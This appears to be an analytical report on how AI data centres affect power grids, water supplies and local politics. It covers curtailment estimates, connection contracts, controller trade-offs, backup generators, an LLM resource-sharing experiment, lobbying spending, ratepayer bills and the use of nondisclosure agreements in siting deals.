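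The larger objection is that the estimate leaves out transmission limits, which can block a campus even in a region with spare generation. Power Magazine reported one critic's view that congestion could eliminate most of the potential. The critic promotes technology for getting more out of existing lines, so he has an interest in making this point, but it is fair. The estimate also leaves out the time power plants need to start up or change output. Norris and colleagues describe their figures as a first-order estimate and say that the country will still need new plants and lines.

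Even if the estimate is correct, its 18 GW for PJM at the 0.5% limit would cover only part of the 30 GW of data centre growth that PJM forecast for 2024 to 2030.

*Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) includes line limits in its simulation of a 1,100 MW data centre on a standard 39-point test network. It lowers the lines' capacity until the operator has to cut the data centre's power about 3% of the time. A battery and a job scheduler respond to the cuts together. The study sets the training workload at 94% of the data centre's peak rate, the most the data centre could deliver after the cuts. The researchers deliberately chose a small, congested network and expect fewer cuts on a larger network with more lines. The result therefore applies to a difficult location, where a developer is most likely to be offered a connection that allows such cuts.

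### Laws and contracts

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025. Customers of 75 MW or more that connect after the end of that year must have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when the state's grid operator, ERCOT, orders forced outages. In a less severe emergency, ERCOT can tell large customers with enough backup generation to run it or reduce their demand. The law also creates a voluntary service in which ERCOT pays large customers to cut demand before an expected emergency.

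The Texas duty applies whether or not a customer gets connected sooner. In Great Britain, by contrast, customers who accept a "non-firm" connection are usually connected earlier because the network company can skip some upgrades. In return, the company can cut some or all of their supply during faults or heavy demand, usually without compensating them.

Google has agreed to 1 GW of demand cuts in its contracts with US utilities, according to *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026). Terrell, who runs Google's advanced energy work, says the company's agreements with Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy use this flexibility to help new data centres connect faster, but that it will be available only at certain sites. The announcement doesn't give the number of hours of cuts or the penalty for failing to respond, which a regulator would need to know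 before deciding that a power plant isn't needed.

An early connection is worth far more to a developer than ordinary payments for cutting demand. If a campus the size of Project Blue's first phase (286 MW and $3.6 billion) were in PJM and could reliably cut a quarter of its demand, that capacity would be worth about $8.5 million a year at the July auction price. A year's delay would cost the developer about $288 million if it could earn 8% on the money elsewhere. Once the campus is connected, the utility has given up its best incentive, so the contract has to make the developer's promise to cut demand binding for later years.

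Utilities and operators disagree about how to make data centres' power use flexible, and *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reports that they are still looking for common rules. Silicon Valley Power in California insists on controlling the circuit breaker of any data centre that wants a faster connection. Anuja Ratnayake of EPRI says operators find this hard to accept because a sudden cut could damage their equipment. Suddenly disconnecting a very large campus could also disrupt the grid. PJM's own plan for compulsory cuts failed at FERC for other reasons.

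### Leaks, forecasts and shared control of water

Water utilities use similar software to detect leaks and forecast demand. A leak detector compares flow, pressure or sound in the pipes with a model's predictions and flags the differences. A demand forecast helps a utility fill its tanks before a hot afternoon. Akinade and colleagues cite accuracies of 95 to 99% for such tools, but accuracy can be a poor measure of usefulness. If 10 of 1,000 pipe sections leak, a detector that never reports a leak is still 99% accurate.

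Akinade and colleagues cite pilot projects that reduced water losses by 15%. Suppose a town treats 5 million gallons per day (MGD) and loses 19.5% of it, the US average. A 15% reduction in those losses would save about 0.15 MGD. The campus in the invented town uses 0.3 MGD on average and 1.8 MGD on its peak day, so the saving would cover half of its average use but only 8% of its peak. Even if a utility repeated a typical pilot result across a whole town, the saving would be well below the campus's demand. This is consistent with Akinade and colleagues finding no peer-reviewed evidence of such an offset at operational scale.

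Han and colleagues suggest switching between water-based and electric cooling, which they call a "water battery". Coordinated control could automate the switch using hourly forecasts of the grid's spare capacity, the level of the town's tanks and the weather.

Automated management of power and water works best when the two systems are short at different times. Akinade and colleagues argue that in hot climates, cooling, household water use and power demand all peak when rivers are low. Moving water use by a few hours can still help a pump station, but if a treatment plant is already at full output, the data centre campus has to use less water over the whole day. Utilities' control systems also don't share readings with data centres' cooling controllers.

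### Whose losses the controller counts

Suppose a campus has promised to take 10 MW less from the grid for three hours on a hot afternoon. Its controller has three ways to do so, with these invented costs:

| Option | Cost to the company | Cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the computing | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| Run diesel generators | $5,000 | $10,000 in harm from pollution | $15,000 |
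| Switch to evaporative cooling | $1,000 | $20,000 from water restrictions in town | $21,000 |

A controller that minimises the company's total cost switches to evaporative cooling, the worst choice for all parties combined. The grid operator sees a successful 10 MW cut, but the water utility faces a sudden rise in demand, much as it would in the game where two firms choose their cooling.

If the town caps the campus's water use, the controller switches to diesel generators. The total falls to $15,000, but the burden shifts from water customers to people living near the generators. The controller slows the computing only if another rule also restricts the generators. A regulator could instead charge the company for both kinds of harm, but somebody would have to put a price on them. A cap avoids that, as long as officials know the safe limit.

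Counting everyone's losses in dollars doesn't make the outcome fair. If a regional controller had to cut power to either a data centre, where a lost kilowatt-hour costs $5, or a neighbourhood, where the loss is valued at $2, it would cut the neighbourhood's power every time. The $2 may reflect what households can afford to pay to avoid an outage, and it may leave out the danger to a sick person without air conditioning. A rule that protects homes first would cost more in total but might well be better.

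Emerald AI's software makes a milder version of this choice among computing jobs. In Phoenix, its "greedy" setting cut power use by slowing the most flexible jobs and affected as few as possible, while its "fair" setting spread the slowdown more evenly. Both met the power target. The jobs' owners had limits on how much performance they could lose, and the software treated those limits as binding. The controller has no such limit for residents unless a permit or contract requires one.

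### Who sets the rules and who can appeal

Mansi Shah of Emerald AI told Trabish that the power utility sets the largest cut, the shortest notice, the number of events and their length. The data centre sets "hard floors" to protect its critical work and equipment. The software finds a plan that meets both sets of limits. The town, the water utility and the neighbours are not parties to this agreement, though a cut can affect all three.

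Emerald AI's software gives the electric utility a record of whether the data centre met its target for reducing grid power use. A water manager would also need to know when the campus changed its cooling, and an air regulator would need to know how long the generators ran. Without those records, residents who suspect that a reduction in grid power use caused low water pressure or bad air would have trouble proving it.

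Some residents would have few ways to object to the controller's decisions. An electricity customer can complain to a state regulator, and a company that rents computing time can enforce its contract, but a household on a different water system from the campus may have no standing with either utility. Regulators could partly address this by approving the controller's limits in advance and publishing a log of events, which need not reveal what the computers were doing.

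### Backup generators and sudden disconnections

Running generators lets a data centre meet a curtailment request without slowing any computing, so many operators will prefer it. If a 100 MW campus met the whole 0.25% curtailment in the Duke estimate with diesel, its generators would produce about 2,190 megawatt-hours a year, spread over 85 hours. At the 1% limit, they would produce 8,760 megawatt-hours over 366 hours. The Nicholas Institute, the Duke centre that published the estimate, has noted the concern that diesel generators could run more often if grid operators disconnect data centres at times of peak demand. The pollution would probably come on hot afternoons, when smog also tends to be worst, and several campuses in one district might run their generators at once.

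This could still be better than a new gas plant that runs all year, especially if the generators have pollution controls. But the people next door would be exposed to the exhaust, as with xAI's turbines in Memphis, while electricity customers across the region would benefit. Batteries avoid local exhaust, though they need recharging and may not last through a long shortage. The developer Verrus plans to use them in place of diesel generators. Roberts (2026) reports in *How to build a more flexible, quieter, less obnoxious data center* that both of Verrus's proposed sites, in Michigan and Oregon, still face fierce local opposition.

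Data centres already switch to backup power automatically, but not always when this helps the grid. In July 2024, a fault in Northern Virginia lasted less than a tenth of a second. Protection systems at dozens of data centres treated the voltage dip as an outage and took about 1,500 MW of demand off the grid. Voltage then rose too high, and operators had to intervene manually, according to NLR, a US government energy laboratory. The systems worked as designed, but their control rules protected only the owner's equipment and shifted risk to everyone else on the network. Mughees and colleagues list 26 similar events in Texas between 2023 and 2025, each involving more than 100 MW.

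### Experiments with AI agents that share a resource

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues tested whether AI agents can share a resource without exhausting it. They gave five agents, each run by a language model, a simulated lake that could hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decided how much to catch and then talked. The remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's limit, but the stock collapsed if it fell below five tonnes. From a full lake, each agent could take ten tonnes and the stock would still recover fully.

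Most of the models overfished, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Agents did better when they could talk, and better still when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

The lake resembles an aquifer, where heavy pumping this year leaves less for the next. It is a poor model of a substation or a treatment plant, where heavy use one day doesn't reduce the capacity available the next. Utilities also have meters, contracts and the power to disconnect customers, which the agents lacked. The controllers in the Phoenix and London trials were scheduling programs that followed a target, so the fishing results don't predict their behaviour.

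A more realistic test for a utility would put several campus controllers on one simulated network and send them all the same signal. If ten campuses each cut 25 MW at five o'clock and restore it at eight, demand on the grid rises by 250 MW within minutes, even though every controller has followed its instructions. Staggering the restarts would prevent this sudden rise, but someone would need access to all ten schedules to coordinate them.

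## Lobbying, secrecy and lawsuits

Permits, contracts and tariffs set limits on the software that cuts a data centre's power. Companies and their opponents can lobby or sue to change those limits.

| Route | Who decides | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Tax law | Legislators and governors | How much revenue other taxpayers have to replace |
| Tariff case | State utility commission | Who pays for equipment that a data centre doesn't use |
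| Grid operator's rules | Member companies, then the board and FERC | How far costs spread across state lines |
| Disclosure rule | Legislators or councils | What residents know before officials sign a deal |
| Zoning limit | State legislators or courts | Whether a town can refuse a campus |
| Election | Voters | Who makes most of these decisions |
| Lawsuit | A judge, or the parties if they settle | Whether a refusal stands, and on what terms |

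Members of the grid operator PJM vote in five sectors, such as power plant owners and large customers, and a proposal normally needs two-thirds support. In November 2025, they voted on a dozen plans for connecting large loads, but none passed, so the decision fell to PJM's board. Households have no vote, though state consumer advocates take part.

### Where utilities and developers agree

An investor-owned utility earns a return on what it builds, so it can gain from a new campus even if other customers pay part of the cost. At a 9% return before tax, Entergy would earn about $288 million on its $3.2 billion of gas plants for Meta in their first year. A utility that supports a data centre therefore has a financial interest in concluding that the region needs new plants.

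The two sides' shared interest weakens over the question of who pays if the campus closes. AEP Ohio and consumer groups supported Ohio's minimum-payment tariff for data centres. Hendrix (2025) reports in *Amidst Boom, Data Center Lobby Expands Its Influence, Spending, and Tactics* that the Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, fought the tariff and lost.

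Months later, Governor Mike DeWine vetoed a budget provision that would have stopped Ohio from granting new sales-tax exemptions to data centres. The coalition had lobbied against the provision. DeWine has since imposed a moratorium on exemptions himself.

### What the spending figures cover

Cama (2026), in *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge*, counted more than 200 companies and groups that lobbied the federal government on data centres between April and June 2026, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. Their reports list the subjects they lobbied on but not how much they spent on each. A group's total is therefore a fairly accurate measure of its spending on data centres only if it works on little else, as the coalition does.

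The coalition spent $123,000 in the first quarter of 2025, $125,000 in the second and $360,000 in the third, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics. Spotlight PA (2026) reports more than $500,000 for the fourth quarter, bringing the year's total to at least $1.1 million. The table compares this total with those from Cama, Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* and Techstrong, a technology publisher.

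| Who | Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Coalition | 2025 | At least $1.1 million | Federal lobbying for the data centre industry |
| Clients of Washington lobbyists | 2025 | Almost $130 million | AI in general |
| Pacific Gas and Electric | April to June 2026 | $3.5 million | All subjects |
| Southern Company | April to June 2026 | $3.2 million | All subjects |
| 50 organisations that named the Ratepayer Protection Act | April to June 2026 | $42.4 million | All subjects |
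| Food & Water Watch, which wants a moratorium | April to June 2026 | Less than $5,000 | All subjects |

The $42.4 million is the 50 organisations' total lobbying spending, not just what they spent on this bill. If they devoted 1% of their effort to the bill, they spent about $0.4 million on it, and if they devoted 10%, about $4.2 million. The number of lobbyists who named data centres in their filings is a little more informative. It rose from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, but it doesn't show how much of their time each lobbyist spent on data centres.

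Campaign money is even harder to attribute to data centres. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Meta prepared to spend $65 million on state races in 2026. On the other side, the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules. All three efforts concern AI policy in general, so including them in the data centre total would greatly inflate it.

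The coalition's own political committee works on a smaller scale. Hendrix reports that in Virginia it gave $50,000 to leadership committees in the House of Delegates and smaller sums to 34 state lawmakers. Bisnow's *Data Center Lobbying Muscle Shifts To Statehouses As Local Battles Boil* describes technology companies shifting more of their lobbying to states and towns, where federal lobbying reports don't cover it.

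Data centre companies can also pay for experts in tariff cases. In an Indiana case over connection terms, Google and Amazon each filed testimony and the coalition brought its own experts, according to Ben Inskeep of the Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer group. His group still took part in the settlement that regulators approved. Opponents of data centres can win without matching the industry's budget, as they did in local ballots in November 2026.

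### The Ratepayer Protection Act

H.R. 9340, a federal bill, would require every state to consider a standard under which large customers pay the full cost of the new generation and transmission they need. The main dispute was over which customers the bill should cover.

The first version of the Ratepayer Protection Act applied to projects with a peak demand of 100 MW or more. The Data Center Coalition, Microsoft and Google supported it, according to Davidson (2026), in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*. Before the House energy committee voted on 21 July, its leaders limited the bill to data centres. The coalition objected that growth in other industries could also raise household bills. Steel makers and other industrial power users welcomed the change.

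The committee approved the narrower bill by 52 votes to 0, and the full House passed it on 16 September by 417 to 3. A new steelworks needing 150 MW would have faced the same standard as a data centre under the first version, but its costs could stay in the common pool under the narrower bill.

The steel makers got the change they asked for, but that doesn't prove they caused it. Voters were angry about data centres, and both lead sponsors were in competitive races, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). The committee's leaders may have narrowed the bill for electoral reasons alone. Organisations also tend to lobby most on bills that already look likely to advance. Better evidence would be correspondence showing that a sponsor adopted a lobbyist's wording, or a comparison with similar bills that attracted little lobbying.

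Senator Jon Husted of Ohio tried and failed to win quick Senate passage of a ratepayer bill aimed at data centre buildout (Roll Call, *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate*, 2026). A second attempt had also failed by 30 September (Roll Call, *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again*, 2026).

The House ratepayer protection bill would probably have had little direct effect, because a state could consider its standard and reject it. Senator Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, said the bill did nothing meaningful about rising costs. He has proposed making large customers finance the grid equipment they need. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" tariffs that states were already adopting (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

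### A water disclosure bill in California

State legislators have also tried to make data centres report their water use. In January 2025 Diane Papan, a member of the California Assembly, introduced such a bill, AB 93. The version that reached the governor would have required new data centres to estimate their water use for their supplier before applying for a business licence, and existing ones to report their actual use when renewing their licences.

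Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October. He wrote that he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements on the industry without understanding the effect on businesses and their customers. The veto suited companies that wanted to keep their water use private, but his stated reason could equally have been sincere.

The Data Center Coalition has argued that publishing energy use could reveal trade secrets, including what kind of work a data centre does. This argument is more plausible for hourly electricity readings than for annual water use. An annual total would also have left out peak-day use.

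In Congress, Representative Chip Roy's H.R. 9019 would require a range of disclosures about data centres. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, also prioritises transparency about power and water, so the idea has support on both sides of the wider dispute. The federal Energy Information Administration has started collecting some energy statistics on data centres.

### How common confidentiality agreements are

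Companies can use nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) to keep a project private even where no law protects their information. Sociologist Eric Bonds and student Viktor Newby sent records requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data centre. They found at least one NDA in 25 of 31 localities, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*.

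Many of these agreements protect more than trade secrets. They often cover "any discussion, negotiations, or proposals and counterproposals" between the two sides, according to researchers quoted in FXBG Advance's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*. In western Virginia, a water authority cited an NDA when it blacked out a data centre's water use in a contract, and a local news outlet sued for the figures (WVTF, 2026).

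In Louisiana, elected officials have signed at least 54 NDAs since early 2024 for data centres and other projects, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Several concerned a $3.6 billion campus that the developer Applied Digital is building in Rapides Parish. State officials signed the first of these in December 2024. A local development board approved the deal on 23 April 2026 after little public discussion, and most of the public argument took place at a town hall in June.

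### The reasons companies give

*Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026) reports that developers want to stop rival towns from learning which sites they are comparing, and to protect financing plans, engineering designs and the names of possible tenants. Susan Bourgeois, who runs Louisiana's economic development agency, says companies share more with officials when a nondisclosure agreement protects them.

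Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, gives securities law as his main reason for using NDAs. An unannounced campus can be inside information about a listed company, and an NDA protects officials who might not know the rules on insider trading. This is a fair reason for silence before an announcement, but it doesn't explain why the Rapides project's environmental study was still private in June, after the state had announced the campus.

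Another Louisiana parish, West Feliciana, refused to sign NDAs and still attracted a $10 billion data centre. Its officials posted the land appraisals, the water and power agreements and the final contract online. Residents still worry about water, noise and tax incentives, but they can read the terms. The case contradicts the claim that these deals always require an NDA, though it doesn't show that every developer would accept such openness.

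### What secrecy does to the bargaining

Negotiating under an NDA or through an anonymous shell company can help developers get better deals on land and subsidies and play locations off against each other, according to an industry source, Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026).

Suppose a campus would pay either of two towns $10 million in tax. The developer tells each town that the other has offered to accept $8 million. Neither has, but their NDAs stop them from checking with each other. If both match the false offer, the town that wins gives up $2 million unnecessarily. Secrecy also prevents towns from pooling their cost estimates, which makes the winner's curse more likely.

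Residents who learn of a project only after the vote also lose bargaining power, because they can no longer demand a cap on peak water use as a condition of approval.

### Laws and promises to end NDAs

Legislators in more than a dozen states introduced bills against non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), but only Delaware's had passed a legislature by 21 August 2026, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). Business groups opposed many of the bills. As introduced in May, Delaware's *Senate Bill 312* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) would stop state agencies, counties and towns from using NDAs to hide information about data centres of 100 MW or more.

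Pennsylvania's governor has banned NDAs on data centre projects at the agencies he oversees, but the ban does not cover towns and counties. The New Jersey Senate passed a bill to ban them in October, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026). In North Dakota, an industry representative warned that a transparency bill could "halt or unwind a project" over a paperwork violation, News From The States reported.

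A Florida law signed in May lets cities and counties keep data centre proposals confidential for up to 12 months, according to WUSF (2026). In Rapides Parish, such a limit would have ended Louisiana's first agreements about four months before the vote, but not those that the local board signed in January 2026. Ending confidentiality a set time before the vote, for example 90 days, would protect residents more reliably than a limit that starts when an official signs.

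Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would voluntarily stop using NDAs with local governments, and Amazon followed in October and OpenAI in November. Saxena notes that these promises don't always cover partners and contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

### Developers' lawsuits against local governments

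Hill County, Texas, imposed a one-year ban on data centre development in its rural areas but withdrew it after a developer sued, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. The ban was vulnerable because Texas counties have much weaker zoning powers than cities. The state's governor has since paused data centre construction, and a challenge to a county's powers wouldn't necessarily work against the state.

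In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community near Ann Arbor, Michigan, refused to rezone land for a data centre campus of more than 1,000 MW. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate land use. The township settled the following month on public terms and let the project proceed. In return, the developer agreed to pay about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects, accept noise limits and use closed-loop cooling.

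A settlement like this doesn't show that the refusal was illegal. Suppose a township values stopping a campus at $3 million, has an even chance of winning and would spend $2 million on lawyers. Fighting is worth $1.5 million on average, which is less than the legal fees, so the township does better to settle even if the developer pays it nothing. A larger city with the same legal case could afford to continue. Against a small town, a developer may need only to keep the case going until the town can't pay its lawyers. Opponents of data centres also sue, as they did over Project Blue, but they usually need a court ruling to stop a project that officials want.

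### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, buy or fund enough new generation for their data centres and to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect them, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. By September more than 300 organisations had signed, including many utilities.

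The White House's *RATEPAYER PROTECTION PLEDGE PROCLAMATION* (2026) declares the pledge's commitments to be national policy but does not give customers a way to enforce them. The law firm Perkins Coie describes the pledge as industry self-commitment rather than a new legal mandate in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*. The commitments become enforceable when a company puts them in a contract or a regulator puts them in a tariff.

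Delaware enacted a law in August that requires its main electric utility to create a separate, higher rate for the largest data centres, according to WHYY's *Delaware governor signs legislation*. These data centres must pay for new wires and for capacity "whenever possible" and reduce their power use at peak times. Florida's law requires its utility commission to write tariffs that "reasonably ensure" each large customer bears its full cost of service. Both phrases are open to interpretation, but customers can dispute their meaning before a regulator.

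Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would ask for electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres and wouldn't seek local property tax cuts. Anthropic said in February that it would pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and cover the electricity price increases the data centres cause. Covering price increases goes further than paying for grid upgrades, but someone has to estimate those increases, and Anthropic has an interest in a low estimate.

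The hardest part of judging whether a company has kept the pledge is deciding which costs it covers. For example, the pledge implies that Meta should pay for Entergy's $550 million transmission line in Louisiana if the line counts as an upgrade for Meta's campus. If it counts as a general improvement to the grid, Meta can leave part of the cost to Entergy's other customers and still say that it has kept the pledge.

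PJM's July auction, its first main auction after the pledge, brought in little new capacity. This is weak evidence that the companies have broken their promise, because four months was too short to build power plants. A fairer test would compare each company's new demand with the new supply it has paid for, campus by campus, and check what other customers paid for the connecting lines.

### Claims of foreign amplification

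Some people claim that foreign accounts are behind part of the online opposition. To support this, an investigator would have to show that people abroad control the accounts in a coordinated way and that the posts reached residents who then acted differently. Hostile posts alone don't show either. The Reddit study by Koyama and colleagues can't settle the question because it sorts posts by their position on data centres and doesn't trace who wrote them.

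Reach is also a poor measure of persuasion. Virginia Connects, a group the Data Center Coalition set up to promote the industry, had fewer than 200 YouTube subscribers, yet one of its advertised videos drew 5.7 million views. Even so, opposition in Virginia continued to grow. A foreign campaign could likewise draw many views and have little effect.

Votes and lawsuits are harder to fake from abroad than online posts. Local election officials check who is entitled to vote, and residents spoke at the Rapides town hall in person, under their own names. Foreign posts could still have influenced some of them, but their complaint that officials had signed non-disclosure agreements was true.
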